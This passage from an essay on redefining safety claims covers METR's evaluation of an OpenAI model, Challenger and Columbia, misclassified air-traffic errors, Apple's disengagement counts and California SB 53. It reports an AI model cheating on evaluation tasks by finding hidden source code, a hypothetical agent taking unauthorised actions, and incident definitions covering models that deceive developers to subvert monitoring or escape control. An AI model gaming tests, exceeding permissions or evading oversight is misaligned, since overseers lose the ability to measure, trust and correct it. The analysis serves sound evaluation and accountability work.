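The results differ so much because of the long tasks. Counting the cheating runs on those tasks as failures pulls the curve down so that it crosses 50% early, while counting them as successes keeps it above 50% until far beyond the longest tasks, which take people about a day. METR regards any figure above 16 hours as unreliable with this suite. If METR discards the cheating runs, several of the most informative long tasks have no data left, which is why the interval runs up to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Sol's rank among its rivals also depends on how the cheating runs are counted. Transformer's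 *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put it roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

METR didn't redefine anything here, but its figures can illustrate how the four steps apply to a claim about Sol. If someone had claimed before the test that Sol's horizon was under 16 hours, D0 would count cheating as failure, because METR's standard rule was already in place. The estimate under D0 is 11.3 hours, but the interval extends to 40, so the claim would be indeterminate. A critic couldn't refute it with the 270-hour figure, because that figure uses a different definition of success.

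The standard rule also gives the lowest of the three estimates, which is the most reassuring one when the ability is dangerous, so keeping the original definition is not always the cautious choice. A model that can find hidden source code has shown some skill, even if the task was meant to measure a different one. Someone worried about what Sol could do might have good reason to prefer another rule, but they would then be making a new claim.

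Fixing a rule in advance doesn't settle how it applies to every case. METR had defined cheating before it scored Sol, but people still had to judge whether each run met the definition. Software and staff flag suspicious runs after they finish, and several human reviewers decide which ones to rescore.

METR considered none of the three figures robust, but still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, so the conclusion depends partly on OpenAI's own data but not on the 11.3-hour figure. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The measurement problem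 was apparently not unique to Sol. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

### Is the new definition any good?

The four steps establish what happened to the old claim, but not whether the developer was right to change its definition. Experience from psychology helps with that second question. Many psychologists now preregister their studies by writing down their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data, but they often depart from the plan. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan* reports that scholars at KU Leuven examined 23 papers and found that all but two had departed from their plans, and that only one had fully disclosed every departure. *The potential of preregistration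 in psychology* (2024) reports that rules about which data to exclude are among the main points on which published studies differ from their plans. The agent developer's exclusion of "set-up errors" is a difference of this kind.

When nearly everyone departs from their plans, a departure is poor evidence of bad faith. In *Best Laid Plans*, Willroth and Atherton (2024) accept that researchers have many reasons to deviate and ask them to document and report their deviations. Daniel Lakens goes further in *When and how to deviate from a preregistration* (2024) and judges a deviation by how it affects the severity of the test and the validity of the conclusion. For example, if an assumption behind the planned analysis turns out to be false, following the plan could produce a worse answer than departing from it.

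For a safety claim, the same approach leads to five questions:

- When did the developer make the change, compared with when it saw or expected the evidence?
- Does it have a reason that doesn't depend on the result?
- Does the new definition remove favourable evidence as well as unfavourable?
- Does it rule out anything that the old one allowed?
- Has the developer rescored its old evidence?

Each can mislead, and the 40 runs show how.

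A late redefinition can be sensible, although its timing is the easiest thing to be suspicious of. Suppose the developer adopted D1 the morning after it counted ten bad runs, but the logs of the eight excluded runs show that the test server had sent the agent an out-of-date permissions file, which allowed exactly what the agent went on to do. Nobody had reason to open those logs until the bad result came in. The change would then be sensible if the developer wants to know whether its agent obeys the permissions it receives.

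Mayo gives a real example of a sound hypothesis formed after the evidence was in. Somebody had dented her 1976 Camaro, and she looked for a car whose tail fin matched the dent. She used the dent both to choose her hypothesis about the kind of car and to support it. This was still a good test, because hardly anything except that kind of fin could have made a dent of that shape. On Error Statistics she makes the same point about searching a full DNA database for a criminal. The police have no suspect before they search, but a match is strong evidence if the test hardly ever gives a false one.

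A change made before the official test can still be a bad one. A developer could see a result of 25% in an unpublished pilot, rewrite its definition before the official test, and still have a timeline that looks clean. Outsiders often can't check the dates at all. The Meta-Research Center's *Multi-Stage Registration* describes an honest researcher who removed some data before he analysed it but has no record to prove this, so others have to take his word for it.

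**An independent reason** is one that would persuade somebody who didn't know the result. The developer could give an engineer the set-up files for all 40 runs, without any record of what the agent did, and ask her to pick out the faulty ones. If she had picked eight at random, the chance that all eight would be among the ten bad runs is

C(10, 8) / C(40, 8) = 45 / 76,904,685

or less than one in a million. So if she does pick the developer's eight, the faults and the bad runs clearly go together, and the old data have given D1 a severe test even though D1 came later. A good reason may still be a selected one. The developer might have found a dozen real faults in its tests, some of which made the agent look better than it was, and corrected only the fault that hurt its score.

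**The removal of favourable evidence** exposes something odd about the figure of 2 in 40. The developer stopped counting eight runs as bad but left them in the total, as though the agent had behaved well in them. If a faulty set-up makes a run uninformative, the run should disappear from both numbers:

2 / 32 = 6.25%

The agent is now over the limit again. If the same fault had also affected 12 of the 30 good runs, the developer would have to exclude those too, and the result would be 2 in 20, or 10%. Some errors, however, can bias a result in only one direction. If a faulty logger had recorded actions that the agent never took, it could only have made good runs look bad. The developer would then be right to correct the eight runs and keep them in the total, even though the correction removes only unfavourable results.

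Lakatos looked for **a new prohibition** in a revised theory. If D1 names the out-of-date permissions file as the fault, it suggests that the bad runs will mostly stop once somebody replaces the file, and the fresh runs can disprove that. If D1 excludes "runs that our engineers consider unrepresentative", it suggests no such outcome. But a new prohibition can be trivial. If the agent has no access to email, for example, the developer could still add that it must never send one. And some good changes, such as a rule against counting the same run twice, prohibit nothing new.

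Rescoring earlier tests matters because a new definition that discounts a recent failure may also invalidate an earlier success. If the developer passed an earlier test with the same faulty server, it should apply D1 to those runs as well. METR did something comparable when it revised its suite of tasks. It still publishes its original series of time horizons, which runs to models of November 2025, alongside the current one, and it makes its raw data and analysis code public. A developer that doesn't rescore may have a good reason, for example that its older logs never recorded which permissions file the agent received. One that does may have first checked privately that the results would be favorable.

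The answers can't be added up into a score, because one can outweigh another. Bad timing matters little if the engineer picked out the same eight runs without seeing the results. A definition that lets the developer exclude whatever it likes is weak even if the timing was good. If the out-of-date file appeared in the logs and the agent passed a fresh test of 40 runs, the developer would have a good case for D1. It would still have to say that its first claim was false, because under the definition it had given its customers, the agent took an unauthorised action in a quarter of its runs.

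## Narrowing a hazard after damage is found: the Space Shuttle's O-rings and foam

NASA lost two space shuttles to faults it had seen on earlier flights. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, when hot gas leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, because a piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. Each accident killed all seven people on board.

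The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the O-ring and foam problems had much the same history. The designers had not expected the damage. Engineers then found it on shuttles that had returned safely, and managers kept flying because they had decided the damage was acceptable.

### The joint and its two seals

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's boosters in segments, which workers stacked at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran round every joint between segments (a "field joint") to keep the burning gas inside. Putty shielded them from the heat. Thiokol expected the pressure at ignition to push the putty inwards and compress the air behind it. The compressed air would then press the first O-ring, the primary, into the gap to seal the joint. If the primary failed, the secondary was meant to seal the joint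 instead.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reported in 1986 that neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings in the joint. The second shuttle flight, STS-2, proved that expectation wrong. After it landed in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody raised this at the top-level review before the next flight, or entered it in the problem-tracking system at Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA.

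Gas eroded another field joint on flight 41-B in February 1984, and this time Thiokol filed a problem report. Its engineers had calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a laboratory test had shown that an O-ring with 0.095 inches missing still held at 3,000 pounds per square inch. On that basis, NASA approved the next flight, accepting that some erosion might occur.

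The claim was now that gas would never remove enough rubber to break the seal. The damage on STS-2 contradicted the old claim but not the new one, which had a margin of only 0.005 inches, or about 5%. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, later told the Rogers Commission the margin was a factor of two and a half. He was comparing the worst erosion so far in a field joint, 0.053 inches, with a test in which an O-ring had sealed with 0.125 inches missing. A member of the inquiry pointed out that the flight reviews had relied on 0.090 and 0.095 inches, which differ by only 0.005.

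The new claim, as worded, proved false on flight 51-B in April 1985. That June, Thiokol took apart one of the booster's nozzle joints and found that the primary O-ring had eroded by 0.171 inches and had never sealed. The secondary had held but had eroded by 0.032 inches. In 1984 Marshall had presented 0.090 inches as the most erosion possible in both nozzle and field joints. Mulloy explained that the limit applied only if the primary sealed. Perhaps the engineers had always understood it that way, but the rationale presented in 1984 contains no such condition, and a limit on erosion is most needed when the primary doesn't seal.

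Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on the inquiry, told Mulloy that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, the analysis for the field joint should at least be suspect. He replied that technicians had checked the failed joint for leaks at 100 pounds per square inch, a pressure at which the putty could hide a bad seal. They already checked field joints at 200. But the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, which let gas reach the O-rings. Inspectors had found trouble in a field joint on only one of the first nine flights, but they found it on more than half of the flights after NASA raised the pressure to 200.

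### A backup that the records no longer promised

NASA graded each part of the shuttle by what would happen if it failed. In November 1980 it graded the field joint Criticality 1R, which meant that a failure could destroy the shuttle but there was a backup (the R stood for redundancy).

Engineers already had evidence that the backup O-ring might not seal. In 1977 they had filled a booster case with water at high pressure, and the metal at the joint bent apart instead of closing up as they had predicted. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". In later tests the secondary O-ring came completely away from its seat. According to the 1R entry itself, nobody could verify that the backup would work once the pressure passed about 40% of its expected maximum.

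Marshall accepted Ray's conclusion after more tests in 1982 and removed the R on 17 December. The correction conceded that the claim of a dependable backup was false. It also left the joint in breach of a NASA rule that such systems must be able to survive a failure. NASA waived the rule on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two NASA officials told the Rogers Commission that it did so to let the launch go ahead, but the man who signed the waiver denied this.

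Many managers still believed that the secondary O-ring would work as a backup. Glynn Lunney, who had handled the waiver at the Johnson Space Center, testified that he had expected it to work most of the time. When the chairman asked whether experience had shown this, Lunney said he knew of none that had. In February 1985, more than two years after Marshall had removed the R, the top-level review accepted the erosion partly because of "redundancy". Unlike the robot firm, which kept its sentence and changed the meaning, NASA changed the official grade, but its managers kept using a claim of redundancy that its own tests had refuted.

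(The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gives the order the other way round, with the joint demoted from 1 to 1R. The dated documents in the earlier report show that 1R came first, though some records at Thiokol and Marshall still had 1R long after the change.)

### A launch constraint waived six times

Mulloy took the damage on 51-B seriously. In July 1985 he and Marshall's problem assessment committee placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle. Under a 1980 Marshall rule, such a constraint stayed in force until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude it would not occur on the next flight.

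Mulloy described to the Rogers Commission a looser test than the 1980 rule, which required managers to expect no recurrence. He took a constraint to mean that the flight review had to discuss the latest damage and check that it was "within our experience base". A recurrence was then acceptable if it resembled earlier damage, so each flight with damage widened the range of damage that was acceptable on the next.

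Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row. After five of them, inspectors found erosion or signs of heat on the O-rings of a nozzle joint. They didn't find another eroded secondary O-ring, so Mulloy's remedy, the stronger leak check, may have fixed the fault that prompted the constraint. But he hadn't placed a constraint on the field joints, and a field joint failed on Challenger.

By then the tracking system no longer listed the O-ring problem as open. In December 1985 Brian Russell, a manager at Thiokol, had asked for the O-ring problems to be closed, although his company was still looking for a solution. When asked why, he testified, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff at Marshall marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy said they had done so in error.

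### What a safe return can test

The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch and had come home every time. If the joints could never fail, 24 safe returns would be certain. If they destroyed one shuttle in every 100 flights, the chance of 24 safe returns would be

0.99^24 ≈ 0.79

so the record favours perfect joints over such dangerous ones by only about 1.3 to 1. Even if the joints destroyed one shuttle in 25, there would be a 38% chance of getting through 24 flights without an accident.

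The flights tested the redefined margin even less. They showed that an O-ring could lose about 0.05 inches and still seal, but no field joint on a recovered booster had lost more than 0.053 inches, so none had tested whether a joint could survive a loss of 0.090 inches. That part of the claim rested on a calculation and a laboratory test.

No shuttle had flown in severe cold either. The coldest launch had been flight 51-C in January 1985, when the joints were at 53°F (12°C). On that flight, hot gas got past the primary O-rings in two field joints, and for the first time a secondary O-ring showed signs of heat. Thiokol judged this "not desirable" but "acceptable". The company then squeezed O-rings between metal plates and moved the plates apart to see whether the rubber would follow. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it still hadn't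 regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In flight, an O-ring had to seal within a fraction of a second. When Challenger took off, the joints were at 31°F, just below freezing.

The flight record did contain a warning about cold, but managers missed it because of how they selected the evidence. On the night before the launch they compared the temperatures of flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern, since there had been damage at 53°F and at 75°F. They left out the flights without damage. By the Rogers Commission's count, O-rings had suffered on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

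C(7, 4) / C(24, 4) = 35 / 10,626

or about one in 300. The investigators chose their cut-off after seeing the data, so the true figure is less impressive, but the pattern was there to find. The undamaged flights could have shown managers that cold was dangerous, and managers had treated them mainly as proof that the shuttle was safe.

### The tank that was not supposed to shed foam

At launch the shuttle's orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew, was attached to a large tank of liquid hydrogen and oxygen. Foam on the outside of the tank prevented ice from forming. Under the design requirements, no debris was to come off the critical zone of the tank, apart from material lost to normal heating. The orbiter's heat shield only had to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip dropped from a table.

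The shuttle did not meet these requirements on its first flight, made by Columbia in April 1981. Debris damaged the heat shield so badly that workers had to replace more than 300 tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that NASA had not met its debris-impact requirements on any mission.

NASA kept its requirements but changed how it classified events that violated them. At first it recorded a serious loss of foam as an "In-Flight Anomaly", which somebody had to resolve, or show to be harmless, before the next launch. The largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam shaped by hand near the struts that joined the orbiter to the tank. When a 19-by-12-inch piece came off on STS-7 in June 1983, NASA opened an anomaly and closed it once workers had repaired the orbiter, although the repair didn't show that the next piece of foam would be harmless. The paperwork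 for the next flight included nothing about fixing the cause.

By 1990 managers were calling foam damage a "turnaround" issue, meaning repair work between flights. In June 1992 a piece 26 inches by 10 came off the ramp area on STS-50, and inspectors found the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. Two NASA offices closed the matter on different grounds. One called the damage an "accepted flight risk", and the other said that foam loss was no safety issue. As the Board defines the terms, they are incompatible:

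- An accepted risk is a threat that people know and understand, that they cannot completely eliminate, and whose circumstances are unlikely to recur.
- If there is "no safety-of-flight issue", people know and understand the threat, and it does not endanger the crew or the vehicle.

Foam loss didn't really meet either definition. NASA did not understand why the foam came off, and the problem was likely to recur, since photographs show it on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures. In 1993 managers used a third label, "in-family", for problems they had met before, analysed and understood. This label made past experience the standard, as Mulloy had done with the O-rings. After STS-87 in November 1997, inspectors counted 109 marks larger than an inch, so NASA classed the damage as "out-of-family". Engineers modified the foam over the next nine flights, and managers closed the anomaly once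 the losses had fallen to an "acceptable level", which according to the Board was merely the level NASA was already used to.

A safe landing could also be a matter of luck, which a list of successful flights would not show. In December 1988, debris from the nose of a booster knocked a tile off Atlantis and exposed the skin beneath to the heat of re-entry. The missing tile happened to be over a thick aluminium plate that covered an antenna. The commander, Robert Gibson, said that without the plate the heat might have burned through.

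### The foam strike on STS-112

On 7 October 2002 a piece of the left bipod ramp, 4 inches by 5 by 12, came off during the launch of STS-112 and gouged the insulation on a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended opening an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done after every earlier ramp loss it noticed. A panel of shuttle managers instead assigned an "action", asking the tank project to find the cause and propose a remedy. The first deadline was 5 December, after the planned launch of the next flight, STS-113. Managers later postponed it until after STS-107, Columbia's last mission.

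The tank project nevertheless had to explain at the review for STS-113 why it was safe to fly. Its manager pointed out on a slide that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights, including three with known losses from the ramp. He also said, wrongly, that the ramp's design hadn't changed. NASA's safety office estimated that the ramp had a 99% chance of keeping its foam. It reached this figure by leaving out three known losses and treating the left and right ramps alike, though only the left had ever shed foam. The Board later found losses from the left ramp on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%.

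The total of 112 flights is beside the point. A flight on which the ramp stays whole can't test whether a piece of the ramp would harm the orbiter. Before Columbia's last flight there had been only six known losses, two of which nobody noticed until after the accident. Imagine that one ramp loss in five destroys the shuttle. The chance of surviving six would still be

0.8^6 ≈ 0.26

Earlier foam losses were weak evidence that a strike on the wing was harmless, because the pieces differed in size and some missed the orbiter. The foam on STS-112 hit a booster, so it did not show what a similar piece would do to a wing. NASA had never tested what ramp foam would do to a wing's leading edge.

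Participants in the STS-113 review chose to call the foam loss an "accepted risk" rather than "not a safety-of-flight issue". This was an improvement because they acknowledged a threat, but it didn't change the tank. Because the foam loss on STS-112 had led only to an "action", the rules did not require anyone to discuss it before STS-107, and the review documents for that flight don't mention it.

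Foam from the same ramp hit Columbia's wing 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003. Engineers estimated the damage from a piece of about 1,200 cubic inches with a model called Crater, which had been checked against pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. Managers declined to request pictures of the wing in orbit. The loss of Columbia refuted the claim that foam was not a safety-of-flight issue, but it couldn't refute "accepted risk" in the same way, because someone who accepts a risk has already allowed for an accident. NASA's mistake there was failing to meet the condition that people understand a threat before they accept it.

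### Did the managers know?

The Rogers inquiry concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risks, apparently because they "got away with it last time". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the inquiry, compared the decisions to Russian roulette. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, the inquiry's view was that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

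The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), after most of a decade in the archives. She had been ready to find misconduct. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she explains that misconduct, as she defined it, required rule violations, so she began with the violations in the official report. The rules allowed waivers, and according to Psych Safety's summary, she found that nobody had broken the rules or gambled with lives that they knew to be in danger.

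Vaughan called the process the "normalization of deviance". She told Times Higher Education that people inside an organisation can come to see as normal what outsiders see as plainly deviant. Her later chapter *System Effects* adds that the shuttle was experimental and something went wrong on every mission, so one more anomaly didn't look like a warning. The engineers also kept making repairs. These seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

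The evidence suggests that not everyone followed the rules and believed the analyses. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report its launch constraint to the next level of management, but it didn't. Some of the people who worked most closely on the joint had also stopped believing that it was safe. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in July 1985 that a failure would kill people, and his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report that October with the word "HELP!" Russell's request to close the problem is especially hard to explain as the result of sincere analysis.

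NASA was also under pressure to launch on time. Before Columbia's last flight, it was trying to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. It also needed STS-113 to fly on time to collect a station crew who were approaching their 180-day limit in orbit. One employee told investigators that such pressure probably affects decisions subconsciously, even when people don't want it to. Linda Ham, who led the management team during Columbia's last mission, had attended the STS-113 review without objecting. While Columbia was in orbit, she wrote in an email that the rationale for flying STS-113 "was lousy then and still is".

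The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave weight to both explanations. It thought the comparison with Russian roulette was possible only in hindsight, because a roulette player knows the gun may be loaded, while NASA's managers judged one launch at a time and thought each decision correct. It also found that schedule and budget had influenced NASA's response to foam and O-rings as much as the official definitions of risk had. These pressures and the definitions reinforced each other. NASA did ground the shuttle, sometimes for months, for problems it classed as serious, such as faulty wiring. But once managers had classed foam as a maintenance matter, they had no reason to delay a launch for it, and without a delay engineers had less time to try to prove them wrong.

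Vaughan's account seems to better explain why so many people approved these flights over so many years, and schedule pressure seems to better explain why the analyses stayed unfinished. A manager can sincerely believe an analysis that nobody has had time to check. After the Columbia accident, the head of the shuttle programme still doubted that foam was the cause and told reporters that managers were "comfortable" with their earlier assessments. He may have been defending himself, but he may equally have meant it. Before the launch, NASA's managers could have honestly said that foam was not dangerous, even though the specification still included the original requirement that the tank shed no debris.

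## Reclassifying failures as non-incidents

After NASA began classifying foam damage as a repair issue to handle between flights, foam kept hitting the shuttle, but nobody had to explain a hit before the next launch. An organisation that publishes a count of its incidents can similarly lower the count by deciding that some of its failures aren't incidents.

The robot firm could do this in three ways. Suppose its January manual counts any overnight hospital stay as a serious incident. A manager could file the cyclist's stay as minor anyway, which misapplies the definition without changing it. The firm could raise the threshold to 48 hours. Or it could have written the January manual to exclude accidents on test runs, in a year when its robots made mostly test runs. In each case, the firm could report "no serious incidents" on its website.

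The verdict on the claim differs in each case. If the manager misfiled the stay, the claim is refuted, and anyone with the manual and the hospital record can show it. If the firm changed the definition, there are two claims to score. If the manual left out test runs from the start, the claim may be true, but it is narrower than most readers thought. The broader claim, that the robots seriously hurt nobody, is either false or untested.

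### Controller errors at Dallas-Fort Worth

The managers of a radar facility in Texas, whose controllers guided aircraft into and out of Dallas-Fort Worth airport, misapplied a very precise safety definition. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules normally required those aircraft to stay 3 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A controller who let them get closer than 90% of that distance had made an "operational error". One who let an aircraft enter a colleague's airspace without coordination had made an "operational deviation". If a pilot broke a regulation, that was a "pilot deviation", and the same event could be both the pilot's fault and the controller's. If the aircraft had stayed far enough apart, the managers could close the case as a "non-event".

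Scovel (2008), in *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON*, found that managers at the facility had misclassified 62 events between 1 November 2005 and 13 July 2007. Calvin Scovel, the US Transportation Department's Inspector General, was following up complaints from three whistleblowers. Of the 62 events, 52 were operational errors, including 15 in the FAA's two most serious categories. A later audit by the Inspector General's office reported that the managers had recorded 39 of the 62 as pilot deviations and 23 as non-events. In one of the non-events, from May 2007, a tower controller hadn't seen an incoming American Eagle flight and cleared a Boeing 757 to take off from a neighbouring runway. The American Eagle pilot never received a clearance to land and had to abandon the approach. FAA safety experts later put this event in the most serious category.

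The managers could choose which measurement to use, so they didn't need to change the definition. The facility had three radar sensors, whose readings of the same event could differ by as much as 300 feet. The controller's screen used one of them. If the screen showed two aircraft too close together, the managers often relied on another sensor that showed a safe distance, so a gap of 800 feet on the screen could become 1,100 feet in the file. They also closed cases on the basis that pilots and controllers had coordinated before the aircraft came too close, when recordings showed they had coordinated afterwards.

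Scovel thought there was "compelling evidence" that the managers did this on purpose. Two of them told his investigators that they saw it as their job to find a way, within the rules, to avoid blaming the controller. Safety staff at the FAA's regional office said managers had ignored them when they pointed out that some of the supposed pilot deviations were obvious controller errors. Scovel could not establish a motive. He found no instruction from the FAA's leadership, and one facility's errors had too little effect on anyone's pay to explain the practice.

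His best statistical evidence was a comparison between Dallas-Fort Worth and similar facilities in the rest of the country. From March to July 2007, managers at Dallas-Fort Worth declared 32 pilot deviations, of which 8, or 25%, should have been operational errors. Elsewhere the figure was 14 of 533, or about 3%. If Dallas-Fort Worth had shared that rate, the chance of eight or more such mistakes among 32 would have been about 1 in 700,000. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the investigators checked recordings for every pilot deviation at Dallas-Fort Worth but only a sample elsewhere. But for the true rate elsewhere to be 25%, they would have had to miss about 119 of 133 errors. The difference rules out bad luck but not incompetence, and Scovel wrote that anyone unconvinced by the evidence of intent would have to conclude that the managers were negligent or incompetent.

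Which it was makes no difference to the facility's safety record. The definition of an operational error stayed the same throughout, so Scovel's team only had to replay the recordings and apply it. The low count of controller errors was false. Whether one case, the whistleblower's event from 4 July 2006, was an error can never be determined, because the FAA routinely destroyed radar data after 45 days and the data for that event was gone.

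Scovel found 11 more losses of separation, not included in the 62, in which controllers had followed a procedure that the assistant manager had authorised for aircraft landing on parallel runways. The assistant manager argued that a loss of separation was permissible during this procedure and therefore wasn't an operational error. Delta does much the same with the hollow cube in Lakatos's dialogue, but the FAA had a written order covering such landings, which its experts said the procedure clearly violated. A local manager has no power to add an exception to a national definition, so he had misapplied it.

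The Inspector General had investigated the same facility before, reporting in 2005 that supervisors had been taking controllers' word for whether they had made errors, a practice that went back to 1996. The facility then began to investigate suspected errors properly, using recordings, but misclassified them. The quality assurance manager, who was supposed to catch this, reported to the managers whose count he was checking. The FAA had promised two years of unannounced visits but made the last one in June 2005. After that it reviewed some radar data remotely and had the facility assess itself on a worksheet, where the managers reported "100% compliance". In August 2007 the FAA gave Dallas-Fort Worth an award as the region's best large facility, and one of the criteria was the number of operational errors.

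No accident had ever been blamed on a Dallas-Fort Worth controller, and the airport had gone more than ten years without a serious accident. But the FAA counts losses of separation to learn of problems before an accident happens, and two aircraft that miss each other by luck look the same in an accident record as two that were never close.

### Apple's "important" disengagements

Apple changed its definition openly. Companies that tested self-driving cars in California had to report "disengagements", in which the car hands control back to the safety driver or the driver takes it. For its first report, Apple gave the state's Department of Motor Vehicles figures in two batches. In its covering letter of December 2018, quoted by AppleInsider, Apple explained that since July it had disclosed only "important disengagements", those that might have led to a safety-related event or a breach of the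 traffic rules.

| Period | Miles driven | What Apple disclosed | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to June 2018 | 24,604 | all disengagements | 76,557 |
| July to November 2018 | 56,135 | important disengagements only | 28 |

The earlier figure is about three disengagements per mile, and the later one is one per 2,005 miles. The rate fell by a factor of more than 6,000, and nobody outside Apple can tell how much of that came from better cars. Some of it may have, since the cars covered more than twice the distance in about a third of the time. But Apple didn't disclose how many of the 76,557 earlier disengagements were important, or how many ordinary ones happened after June, so the two periods can't be compared directly. Apple could have made them comparable by counting a single month both ways.

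Journalists who combined the batches got misleading results. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) gives a rate of one disengagement every 1.1 miles "if the full data is counted". That is roughly all the miles divided by all the disclosed events, but Apple's cars drove about 70% of those miles after the company had stopped disclosing ordinary disengagements. The figure therefore makes Apple's early cars look better than they were and can't be used to judge its later ones.

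Apple had a good reason to want a narrower definition of a disengagement. It told its drivers to take over whenever the car met something beyond its proven abilities, such as roadworks or an approaching ambulance. A company that told its drivers to take over less readily would have reported fewer disengagements and might have run more dangerous tests. Apple (2017) wrote to the DMV on 24 April 2017 and asked the state to count only unexpected events in which the driver had to take control "to prevent a crash or traffic violation". The timing also counts in its favour, because the period covered by its report had begun only ten days earlier and it did not yet have much of a record to protect.

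The details of that letter are less persuasive. Apple wanted to exclude "discretionary decisions" by the driver, such as disengaging the system because the driver thinks another vehicle is approaching too quickly. That disengagement could well have prevented a crash. Apple also asked the DMV to drop a requirement to describe what would have happened without the disengagement, because this "requires speculation". But deciding whether a driver prevented a crash requires the same speculation, and under Apple's definition the company would do it privately before deciding what to report.

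It is unclear whether Apple replaced its own definition or misapplied the state's. MacRumors reported that there was no standard and that each company decided what to count. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the rules the agency adopted in 2026, describes the old regulation as requiring companies to report any deactivation, including routine ones. If that description fits the 2018 rule, Apple left out events it should have reported, although it told the regulator it was leaving them out.

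The later figures don't show how well the cars were doing either, because "disengagements" could mean only the "important" ones or a broader count. Fortune (2021) reported 64 disengagements in 7,544 miles in 2019, or one every 118 miles, and one every 145 miles in 2020. If Apple counted only "important" disengagements, its cars had become about 17 times worse since the autumn of 2018. If Apple had gone back to a broader count, they may have improved a great deal.

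California has since accepted much of Apple's argument. The new rules, which the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, drop disengagement reports because the department concluded that they gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must instead report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction stopped the system from driving reliably. This is still broader than what Apple asked for in 2017, because it includes takeovers where no crash was imminent. The DMV's decision doesn't show how Apple's cars would have scored on the old count after June 2018, so any claim that they had improved by that measure remains untested.

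### A change that raised the count

Changing a definition can also make an organisation look worse. Until September 2007, the FAA called an event a runway incursion only if there was potential for a conflict between aircraft, and tracked the others separately as "surface incidents". From 1 October it used the definition of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency. The FAA's *Annual Runway Safety Report 2009* (2009) quotes this definition, which covers any "incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle, or person" on the protected surface where aircraft take off and land. Runway incursions now included events with no potential for conflict, such as a mower wrongly on an empty runway.

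In *Runway Safety* (2008), Hank Krakowski, who ran the FAA's air traffic organisation, gave Congress the totals under both definitions. The agency's financial year starts in October.

| Financial year | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 370 | 891 |
| 2008, up to 15 September | 388 | 953 |

Including a column for the old definition made it clear that runway incursions rose under both definitions, even though the 2008 figures were two weeks short of a full year. Without that column, the FAA could have attributed the whole increase from 370 to 953 to the new way of counting. The final total for 2008 was 1,009, and the FAA acknowledged a real rise of 13%. It also recategorised its records back to 2005 and labelled the results as estimates.

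This is a much better way to change a definition than Apple's, but it hurt the FAA less than one would think from the totals. The agency's performance target covered only the two most serious categories of incursion, and Krakowski testified that their definitions hadn't changed. There were 24 such incursions in 2007 and 25 in 2008, comfortably within the target. The new definition also made the FAA's own controllers look better, because it added many mistakes by pilots and drivers that had never put aircraft too close together, which reduced the controllers' share of the total. Krakowski pointed this out himself. Somebody who read only that controllers caused 10% of incursions in 2008 could easily have concluded that they had become more careful.

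### What the law counts as an AI incident

The drafters of a new law have no old count to protect, but they can write exclusions that happen to cover the most likely failures. California's Senate Bill 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An event qualifies in any of four ways:

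- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

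The last kind of incident doesn't require anyone to be harmed, but the deception must take place "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

The law's list of critical safety incidents leaves out a lot. If a thief copies a model's weights but has not yet used them to hurt anyone, the theft does not count. A model that escapes its developer's control does not count either if an engineer shuts it down in time. The law's threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, so a model that did $100 million of damage to a company would probably not count.

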